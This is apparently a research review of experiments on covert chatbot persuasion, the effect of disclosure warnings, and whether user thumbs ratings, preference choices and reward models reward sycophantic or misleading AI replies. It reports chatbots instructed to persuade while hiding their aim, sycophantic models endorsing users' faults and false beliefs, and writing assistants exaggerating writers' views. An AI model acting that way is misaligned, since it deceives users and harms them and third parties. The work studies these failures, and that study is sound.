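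Any such comparison requires a group that used an unbiased version of the system. If every customer had used the persuasive assistant, the shop would know only that 22% suspected bias, and could easily dismiss that as ordinary grumbling.

### Suspicion, self-knowledge and satisfaction

The studies also used different questions. The voters rated whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and the book buyers said whether its recommendations were biased. Both questions are about the system, so a user can answer them correctly and still believe that the attempt failed, just as someone might recognise an advertisement and insist that it has no effect on her. Velez and colleagues' questions about the chatbot did not cover whether users' own opinions had changed, so the higher ratings for bias are not evidence that anybody knew their view had changed.

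A satisfaction rating is an even less direct measure of steering than a question about influence. An investor who feels that a conversation influenced her may be pleased, because she wanted an adviser to influence her. The personalised arguments used accurate market data, and she could not have known that the researchers had picked the model's ranking before the conversation began. A good rating was reasonable given what she could see. The book buyers were in a similar position until the researchers told them which titles were sponsored.

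The main sign in these experiments that covert persuasion can make people like a system less is that the voters were less willing to recommend the chatbot. They may have objected to being persuaded, or they may have found it tiresome when a conversation about household budgets kept turning to basic income. A chatbot that brought up basic income more smoothly might avoid the second reaction, and one that flattered its users might raise its ratings. The effect was also small, and it appeared in a survey that compared more than 2,000 people after eight weeks of use, whereas a thumbs-up button collects only a reaction to a single reply.

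## Does a warning or disclosure help people notice or resist?

Warnings and disclosures have had mixed results. The book buyers who saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels still chose sponsored books more than half the time. In two other experiments, both from 2026, a few sentences of warning cut a chatbot's influence by about half, but in an experiment on writing assistants, warnings had no effect. Most of this work builds on an older idea from consumer research.

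### Recognising a sales pitch

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, wrote that theories of persuasion mostly ignored what ordinary people know about it. People learn over the years what salespeople and advertisers want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. In the model, this knowledge can change what an action means to them. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment on a jacket, then remember that he earns commission. She may then discount the compliment, or buy the jacket anyway because she likes it. So people who recognise a tactic have a chance to resist it, but they don't always do so. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the model with inspiring substantial research in consumer psychology, advertising and many other fields.

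Recognizing persuasion also takes attention. In experiments published in 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that a customer busy dealing with a salesperson was less likely than an onlooker to suspect an ulterior motive, unless the motive was obvious. Someone using a chatbot is more like the customer than the onlooker, because she is busy reading its replies and writing her own.

### Thinking that only other people are susceptible

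Even a person who knows the tactics may think they work only on others. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison used the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to believe that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Suppose a thousand viewers of an advertisement rate its influence on themselves at 2 out of 10, on average, and its influence on the average viewer at 5. The two figures can't both be right, because the influence on the average viewer is the average of the thousand individual influences. The viewers may be underestimating the effect on themselves or overestimating the effect on others. Either way, a chatbot user might believe a warning but assume it applies to other people. The bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself, would have the same result.

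In three experiments published in 2002, Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to distinguish advertisements that used a real expert from those that used a false authority, such as a model posing as an expert. In the first experiment, the training made the false authorities less persuasive and the real experts more persuasive. In the second, the effect lasted beyond the session and extended to advertisements the students had not seen before, outside the laboratory.

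In their third experiment, Sagarin and colleagues compared an untrained group with two others. They told one group that deceptive advertisements could fool them. They had the other group judge an advertisement first, then pointed out that its fake expert had fooled anyone who found it even somewhat convincing. This demonstration produced the most resistance. It dispelled people's belief that they could not be fooled, which the researchers called an illusion of invulnerability. They concluded that people resist deceptive persuasion when they recognise that the source is trying to manipulate them unfairly and could succeed.

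### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. In the week before this requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether that knowledge protects people from persuasion (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot, which they presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence, and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

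A third of the participants received no disclosure. Another third saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat. It said that their conversation partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. For the remaining third, the card also said, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." This card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of the chatbot's instructions and explained that the chatbot would hide its aim. The banner for this group repeated that the chatbot's job was to change their opinion. The chatbot had no information about which group each participant was in.

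The table shows the average change in support for the policy, followed by ratings from after the chat, adjusted for people's initial attitudes.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in support (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was manipulative (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
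| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because it told people little they didn't know. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. Disclosing the intent roughly halved the change in support, which was 12.6 points without that disclosure. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so the conversation may not have caused all of that change. But the experiment assigned disclosures at random, so the difference of almost 7 points between groups is solid evidence that disclosing the intent had an effect.

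People who knew the intent reported arguing back more in their heads, but they were barely angrier. The chat records support their reports, since explicit disagreement, such as "not convinced", appeared in 15.5% of their chats, compared with 7.1% of the chats without disclosure. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, but they don't prove that arguing back protected people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about arguing back only after participants had given their final opinion, and people who hadn't changed their minds might have remembered arguing more for that reason.

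People who received no disclosure scored above the midpoint of the awareness scale, perhaps because they knew a campaign was behind the chat. They noticed the persuasion to some degree but still moved by 12.6 points. Even people who had read the chatbot's instructions moved by 6.3 points. Some of them may have found the evidence good and accepted the change knowing how it came about.

### A warning about chatbots in general

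The intent disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the British experiment cannot show which mattered. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much vaguer warning on 3,208 Americans in two studies. The warning said that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that somebody can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. It did not say what the chatbot in the experiment was about to do.

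In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and one group also learned which side the chatbot would take. Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Telling people which side the chatbot was on added little to a general warning. In the second study, attitudes changed by 3.2 points less with the general warning than with no warning, and by 3.5 points less when people also knew the chatbot's side. Both estimates are imprecise, so the two warnings could still differ by a useful amount. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced attitude change by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

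### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had much less success in work published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote short essays on disputed topics. As some of them typed, an AI model suggested phrases that favoured one side.

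In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than a list of the same arguments, which another group read before writing. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. This last comparison is weaker, because people who reject every suggestion may have had different opinions to begin with.

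Few users noticed the AI assistant's influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

The 1,097 participants in the second experiment had given their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks earlier. The views of those who wrote with the AI moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote without it did not. The researchers warned some users about the AI's bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", the senior author, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

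The strength of the warning is a little unclear. Naaman says his team told people the AI would be biased, but Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If it was closer to the standard notice, some users may have skimmed past it out of habit.

### Why the results differ

The reduction in the book experiment is easiest to compare with the others as a share of the persuasive assistant's whole effect. Neutral chat led 26.8% of people to sponsored books, persuasive chat 61.2%, and persuasive chat with a warning and labels 55.5%. So disclosure removed

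(61.2 − 55.5) / (61.2 − 26.8) = 5.7 / 34.4 ≈ 17%

of the effect. Allowing for chance, the reduction in sponsored choices could plausibly have been as large as 12.5 points, or 36% of the effect. This still falls well short of the halving in the political conversations, so the small number of book buyers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Reduction in influence |
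|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot was an AI | Before and during | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its aim and instructions | Before and during | About half |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI models can persuade selectively | Before | About half |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The suggestions were biased | Before or after | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | The assistant would promote some books, and which ones | Before and during | About 17%, possibly chance |

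One good explanation for the failure of the AI label is that it doesn't tell people what the system is trying to do. Salvi and colleagues suspect something similar of their "Sponsored" labels. But knowing the intent was not enough for the book buyers, who also read a warning that the assistant would promote some titles, or for the essay writers who knew that their suggestions were biased.

The subject can't fully explain the difference either, because warnings also failed to reduce the attitude shift among people who wrote about political topics with the biased assistant. Shopping may still have made resistance less likely, because someone who has no particular novel in mind has no opinion to defend, and a sponsored novel may still be good. The assistants in the labelled condition also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no opportunity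 to explain the disclosure away like this.

Timing also does not distinguish the warnings that worked from those that did not. The two effective warnings came before the conversation, but so did the ineffective warnings to book buyers and some of the essay writers. Only Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared a warning beforehand with a debriefing afterwards, and neither worked. When Salvi and colleagues revealed afterwards which titles were sponsored, some people gave up their book, but this was a chance to reverse a purchase, not a test of whether an opinion would return to where it started.

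An explanation based on the form of the influence fits the results better. In a political conversation, the arguments come from an identifiable opponent, so a forewarned user can look for flaws in them. A writer with a biased assistant builds the case herself, so to resist it she would have to argue against her own draft. In the bookshop, the assistant often undersold the other books, which gave people little to argue with. This explanation remains a guess until somebody tests the same warning against each kind of influence.

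Experiments on simpler decisions give some support to the use of warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified items with help from a biased AI. In two experiments, people who were warned followed fewer wrong suggestions. In a third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping them, but it did reduce the bias they carried into decisions they later made on their own. Williams-Ceci suspects that writers may likewise need a warning alongside the biased suggestion.

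Another gap, given Sagarin's results, is that none of these warnings began by showing users that an AI had just changed their own opinion. The debriefing for essay writers came closest, but it could only help them undo an influence that had already happened, whereas Sagarin and colleagues tested whether people resisted the next advertisement.

### Noticing, resisting and giving a lower rating

A warning can change what people notice or how they judge content more than it changes what they do. The book buyers noticed more bias when they saw the labels, but their choices and their ratings of the experience hardly changed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites earlier studies in which disclosure changed how people evaluated AI-generated content more readily than what they selected or shared.

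In the British experiment, disclosing the intent raised awareness of persuasion by 0.49 standard deviations, reduced persuasion by 0.25 and lowered warmth by 0.22, compared with the AI label alone. By the approximation used earlier for the covertly targeted voters, a randomly chosen person who was told the intent had about a 56% chance of giving a lower warmth rating than someone who saw only the label. People who were told the intent also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so they directed some of their disapproval at the organisation behind the chatbot.

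Orchinik and Rand asked people how much they trusted AI in general, before and after the conversation. The warning lowered that trust by less than one point out of 100, a change that could be due to chance. They welcome this as a sign that the warning protected people without making them distrust everything. For a developer, it also means that people can become much harder to persuade while their general trust in AI hardly changes. Ratings of the chatbot itself might have fallen further, though.

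A company that relied on ratings would also have a reason not to disclose its chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had the same instructions in every group, but people who knew what the instructions were rated their enjoyment of the conversation lower, at 64.2 out of 100, compared with 66.8 and 68.3 in the other two groups. Disclosure halved the chatbot's influence, but a company that tested the versions and kept the one with the best ratings would drop the disclosure.

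The accuracy of an intent disclosure also depends on the organisation that writes it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. If a model learned during training to flatter users, there may be no persuasive instruction to disclose. A general warning would still be possible, but both teams tested their warnings in a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as users get used to the warnings.

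## Do users rate an AI lower when it flatters or misleads them?

In most of the experiments described so far, a chatbot argued for a position somebody else had chosen. A flattering chatbot instead supports what the user already thinks, so she has less reason to object and may enjoy the conversation more. Several 2026 studies compared people's ratings of flattering or misleading AI systems with their ratings of franker or more accurate ones. People usually rated the flattering systems at least as highly. The main exception was users who already regretted what they had done.

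### Thumbs ratings of risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as those seeking purely technical help. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for the risk that they would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The risk to beliefs was moderate if Claude endorsed a questionable suspicion and severe if it confirmed a delusion. Value judgements were at risk if users regularly asked Claude whether they were good people, and actions were at risk if they regularly asked it to make significant decisions.

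In a check against human graders, more than 95% of Opus's grades came within one level of the human grade. This is a lenient standard, because a grader who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of conversations in the sample. They gave one more often when the risk was moderate or severe, for all three kinds of risk. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it does not simply reflect a difference in ratings between subjects such as marriage and coding.

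Timing may explain part of the gap. The thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations also became more common, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared risky conversations with the average for the whole period, so risky conversations would have looked better than average even if users had rated them the same as others from that month. But no month's rate was more than 3.9 points above the overall average, so timing can explain at most 3.9 points of the gap.

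Sharma and colleagues point to other limits. They treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so they could not tell which part the user had liked. They also had no alternative replies to compare. A user who asked whether her colleagues were plotting against her, and gave a thumbs up to an emphatic yes, might have done the same for a more careful answer. Still, the researchers argue that if users noticed and disliked these risks, the ratings should have shown it.

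Some conversations contained signs that a risk had become real. For example, users had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, or had sent a relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, and most of them still expressed those beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own.

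These low ratings are partly a result of the method, because Opus often identified such cases by looking for expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". A user who has just told Claude that it made her do something stupid is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The result does show that ratings can reflect harm once a user has recognised it, blamed the chatbot and returned to the conversation to complain. But many people who regret a message probably never return, and those who still believe the conspiracy theory see no reason to complain.

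### Testing a reward model

Sharma and colleagues also tested how a reward model would score risky replies. Opus wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a risky reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each conversation 32 times, and Opus judged which answers supported the distortion. The researchers picked the answer that the reward model scored highest out of N, and measured how the share of risky picks changed as N grew.

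Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are risky and N is 4. If the scores have nothing to do with the risk, the top answer will be risky 50% of the time. If the reward model always scores safe answers higher, the top answer will be risky only when all four are. If it always scores risky answers higher, the top answer will be risky unless all four are safe. The chances in these two extreme cases are

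0.5⁴ ≈ 6% and 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

The researchers used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Increasing N did not substantially change the share of risky answers it picked, which is close to the result expected from a model whose scores are unrelated to the risk. It therefore did not reproduce the preference seen in the thumbs data, but it did not filter out risky answers either. Strong preferences in opposite directions on different prompts may also have cancelled out in the average. The test is rough because the prompts were artificial and Opus sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them.

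### Advice that takes the user's side

Thumbs data cannot show how people would have rated a franker answer to the same question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, randomly varied the answer people received. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes one exchange about someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

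In the first two of three experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four such disputes. They read an AI reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the voters, but they did not know how the vote had gone. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or frank. All participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares those given sycophantic advice with those given frank advice.

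| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, when people discussed their own lives. In the live chats, willingness to repair fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The tone of the reply and its supposed source made no reliable difference.

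Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), quality ratings were 9% higher in both the first experiment and the live chats. The sycophantic model also made people less likely to apologise, yet a company comparing the two models by user ratings would have chosen it.

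The comparison does not separate liking flattery from disliking criticism, because the frank replies to the imagined disputes told people they were in the wrong. There was also no vote on the real conflicts, which the researchers had deliberately kept ambiguous, so some participants may have had good reason to feel in the right. But the researchers assigned participants to the models at random, so the two groups should have contained similar numbers of people who were at fault. The sycophantic model made people more confident in their own case, regardless of how strong that case was.

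In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues also asked how objective the adviser seemed. Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, making them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. This is a correlation, and people who felt vindicated may have decided afterwards that the adviser was objective. Either way, believing that an adviser was objective did not protect people from its flattery.

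In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often than the frank model did. This may have made the flattery harder to spot, because a user absorbed in her own side of an argument may not notice when the model leaves out the other side.

### An accurate assistant that people liked less

If people enjoy flattery, they might rate a more flattering model even higher. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

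The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. A simulated user kept pressing each version for a wrong answer to questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test without this pressure, so the differences in the first row of the table below reflect how readily each one gave in.

Next, 200 Americans each discussed three policies (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the four versions. They used five-point scales to rate how respectful the AI was and how satisfied they were. The table shows these ratings relative to those for the accurate version.

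| | Accurate | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions after which opinions had changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which confidence had fallen | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

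People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. But neither sycophantic version scored reliably higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Another possible reason is that the ordinary model was already sycophantic. On one set of two-choice survey questions, it chose the answer matching the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version.

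The ratings were therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated the ordinary model above the accurate one, and they gave nearly the same ratings to a model whose final answers after pressure were correct on 60% of the questions and one whose final answers were correct on 9%. They could not see that difference directly, because the accuracy test used different questions from the ones they discussed. Naveed and Fain stress that their results do not show that anybody knowingly preferred wrong answers.

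Opinions changed about equally often in all four groups, but the four versions may still have influenced people differently. People moved away from the neutral midpoint in 19% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 28% with the ordinary model. Those who talked to the accurate version were also more likely to end up less confident, though this result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A good adviser might well make people less sure about a contested policy, and they might reasonably find that less satisfying than agreement.

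Tone may also have contributed to the low ratings. The instructions changed the AI's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain cannot tell which change people disliked. If it was the tone, a warmer assistant that disagreed just as readily might get higher ratings.

In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ reliably between versions, although people who used the accurate version added about eight more words than those who used the mildly sycophantic one. The version may matter little on an easy task like this.

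### Writers who preferred a version they had reason to dislike

An AI system can also misrepresent a user to other people. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of these versions, usually slightly. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

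About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated both versions. The AI's version made writers seem clearer and more knowledgeable, but also 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. When asked in general terms what they would accept from an AI assistant, the writers welcomed greater clarity but mostly objected to seeming more extreme, even though they had approved text that had this effect.

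They may not have known about it, so the researchers ran a second study with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the AI's text and again before choosing a version. It warned them about changes that the earlier writers had disliked, for example that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Others saw a notice about welcome changes, a notice about both kinds, or no notice. None of the notices reliably affected how often people edited the text or preferred it.

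Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions probably doesn't explain the preference. But the notices described what AI tends to do and did not show writers how readers had interpreted their own paragraphs, so they may not have noticed the distortion in their own text. A writer could believe the warning and still think her text was an exception, just as people believe that advertising works mainly on others. She also knows what she meant, which makes it hard to see that a stranger would find her a few points more extreme.

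A third study, with 769 writers, offers a better clue. The researchers trained reward models to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem to readers. They had the AI write several versions and used the one whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers also preferred the AI's text less often, in 48.8% of cases rather than 58.9%. Writers liked that the AI's text made them seem clearer, more confident and more knowledgeable, and the milder paragraphs did this less. Readers tend to think a clear, confident writer holds a stronger view, so it was hard to remove the exaggeration without losing the effects writers liked.

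### Why an unwelcome influence can earn a good rating

These results have at least three possible explanations. Users may not notice the flattery or distortion, they may notice it but not mind, or they may mind but value something else in the reply more.

A simple model shows how the explanations differ. Let B be how much a user likes everything else about a reply, c how much she would dislike the distortion if she were sure of it, and p how likely she thinks it is that the reply contains one. Her rating is then roughly

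R = B − p × c.

If she does not notice the distortion, p is close to 0, and if she does not mind it, c is close to 0. If she values something else more, p and c may both be large, but B is larger still. For example, if B is 8, c is 2 and a plainer reply would be worth 5 to her, a convincing warning that raised p from 0 to 1 would lower her rating of the distorted reply from 8 to 6, but she would still choose it. If a developer recorded only her choice, as is common in training data for reward models, the data would not show that she objected.

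The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs are the clearest example of people not noticing that an AI had misled them. Most still held those beliefs, so they saw nothing wrong with the conversations that had encouraged them. Better ratings forms would not help, because users cannot mark down a conversation for a false claim that they still believe.

The investors who received personalised advice reported more influence but rated the model about the same, so they seem closer to noticing the influence and not minding it.

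The best evidence for the third explanation comes from an experiment that let people compare different styles directly. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled AI systems. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who chose the challenging system to say that its advice was the most objective. Many of them apparently wanted something other than the best advice, and their choice accurately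 reflected that.

Even so, the experiment does not show that they recognised the flattery. Someone may choose the system that seemed to understand her best without suspecting that it would have taken anyone's side. The explanations can also apply to the same person. One of Röttger and colleagues' writers might not notice the exaggeration in her paragraph, but still accept it for the sake of clarity if a reader pointed it out.

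The remedy depends on the explanation. If users don't notice that a reply flatters or misleads them, information about that reply might change their ratings. If they notice and don't mind, their approval may be sound. If they value something else more, developers would need to provide it without the distortion, which Röttger and colleagues found difficult. A thumbs up or a preferred answer does not show which explanation is correct.

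### Wanting support, or someone else to decide

People may have good reasons to approve of a system that comforts them or tells them what to do. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the users were not passively manipulated. They asked Claude to write a message or judge an argument, and usually accepted the result with little resistance.

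One of the test prompts shows how reasonable this can be. The user has a report due at five o'clock, has not eaten by early afternoon and cannot think straight, so he asks the AI to decide for him. One reply tells him to eat something now and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to him and ends with a question. Opus classified the direct reply as supporting a distortion, while the reward model scored it 0.838, compared with −0.139 for the other. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would have about a 73% chance of preferring the direct reply. Most people would probably sympathise with that preference, since taking a chatbot's advice to eat lunch does not mean he has lost control of his life.

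So some of the extra thumbs up for risky conversations probably came from people who received the help they wanted. This weakens the claim that the ratings reward harm, but they still aren't a good test for harm, because Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were satisfied too. Similarly, someone who defers to a doctor trusts the doctor to know more than she does and to act in her interests. Her satisfaction reflects that trust, and she could be equally satisfied with a bad doctor.

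Flattering or misleading responses can also harm people other than the user who rates them. When a sycophantic model persuades someone that he has nothing to apologise for, the friend waiting for the apology cannot rate the response. In another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, readers were more persuaded by AI-assisted paragraphs than by the writers' own, but only where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. A writer might be delighted with such a paragraph even though it persuaded readers by giving them a misleading picture of her.

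The wish for emotional support also deserves respect, and a lonely person may have few sources of it besides an AI. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people say such support matters much more to them when it comes from friends and family than from an AI. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, people who regularly discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI rated the conversations as more helpful, and felt better after them, than people who used a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people.

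That difference is small, and the researchers had planned the comparison only as exploratory. If it is real, session ratings would be a poor way to detect it, because a user who feels better after a conversation would probably rate it highly and would be unlikely to blame the chatbot if she later found dinner with her friends a bit disappointing.

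## Do annotators' comparisons record stable preferences?

Annotators are paid to compare pairs of replies. They deliberate more than a user pressing a button, so their choices might record people's preferences more reliably. If so, an annotator who saw the same two replies again should usually pick the same one. Developers who ask annotators to explain or confirm their choices also assume that annotators would notice if a choice had been recorded wrongly.

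### Swapping the chosen reply

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to this kind of work. Fifty people recruited online each made 20 comparisons taken from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After ten of their choices, they were shown a single reply on a new page and asked to explain in writing why they had chosen it. In six cases it was the reply they had chosen. In the other four it was the one they had rejected, shown under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

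Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. An objection counted only if the participant wrote that the reply was not the one they had chosen, a stricter standard than in the experiment with faces, where any sign of noticing was enough. The other 182 explanations fell into three groups.

| What the explanation described | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
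| The reply the participant had chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped reply | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

One comparison concerned why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose a reply about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the reply the participant had not chosen, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply for giving "specific and accurate information" about the brightness.

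This is clear confabulation, but only 42 of the 200 explanations were like it. In 69 cases, people described the reply they had really chosen, so they apparently still remembered it. Wu calls this implicit detection, but a simpler possibility is that they had already decided what to write and did not reread the page. They would then have had a real preference and an accurate reason for it, and Wu would still have counted them as missing the swap. The grouping is also a little uncertain, because AI models did the initial sorting and a second review moved 13 explanations to a different group.

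Twenty participants (40%) showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected at least once, and nine others described the trick only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of these nine may have assumed that the website had a fault, or not wanted to hold up a paid task. A company that waited for annotators to complain would not have heard from any of the nine.

Wu also told 15 AI models acting as judges, most of them now superseded, that they had preferred the reply they had just rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. But when Wu correctly told 13 of the models which reply they had chosen and urged them to reconsider, they gave in at a median rate of 91%.

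### A correct label with a wrong explanation

The swap happened after participants had clicked on their choice. In a real project, the database would contain the reply they had preferred, and the reward model would be trained on a correct label. The percentage of swaps that went unchallenged, 91%, is therefore not an estimate of the percentage of labels that are wrong.

The experiment does undermine checks that rely on annotators to explain or review their past choices. Such checks matter because the records are sometimes wrong. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset in which correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data manually, months after its release. If a similar bug reversed annotators' recorded choices, many annotators might approve the altered record and give reasons for it.

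A swap might also affect later labels. In an earlier experiment with faces, people's later choices moved towards the faces they had wrongly accepted as their own choices. Similarly, an annotator who has just praised a long reply she had rejected might judge the next long reply more favourably, though Wu did not test this. Annotators might notice more swaps at work than in Wu's experiment, because professional platforms often keep both replies on the screen.

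### Reversing labels on purpose

To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu reversed a random share of the labels, from none to 50%, in 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF and trained reward models on them. The two models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma, with two billion. Both are small by commercial standards. Wu then tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with the original labels.

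A reward model's accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the reply that the annotator preferred, and its reward margin is how much higher that score is, on average. The margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed little. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

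The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain why the two measures behave so differently. Suppose that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, and that somebody reverses a random share s of the labels. The share of labels in favour of A is then

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p).

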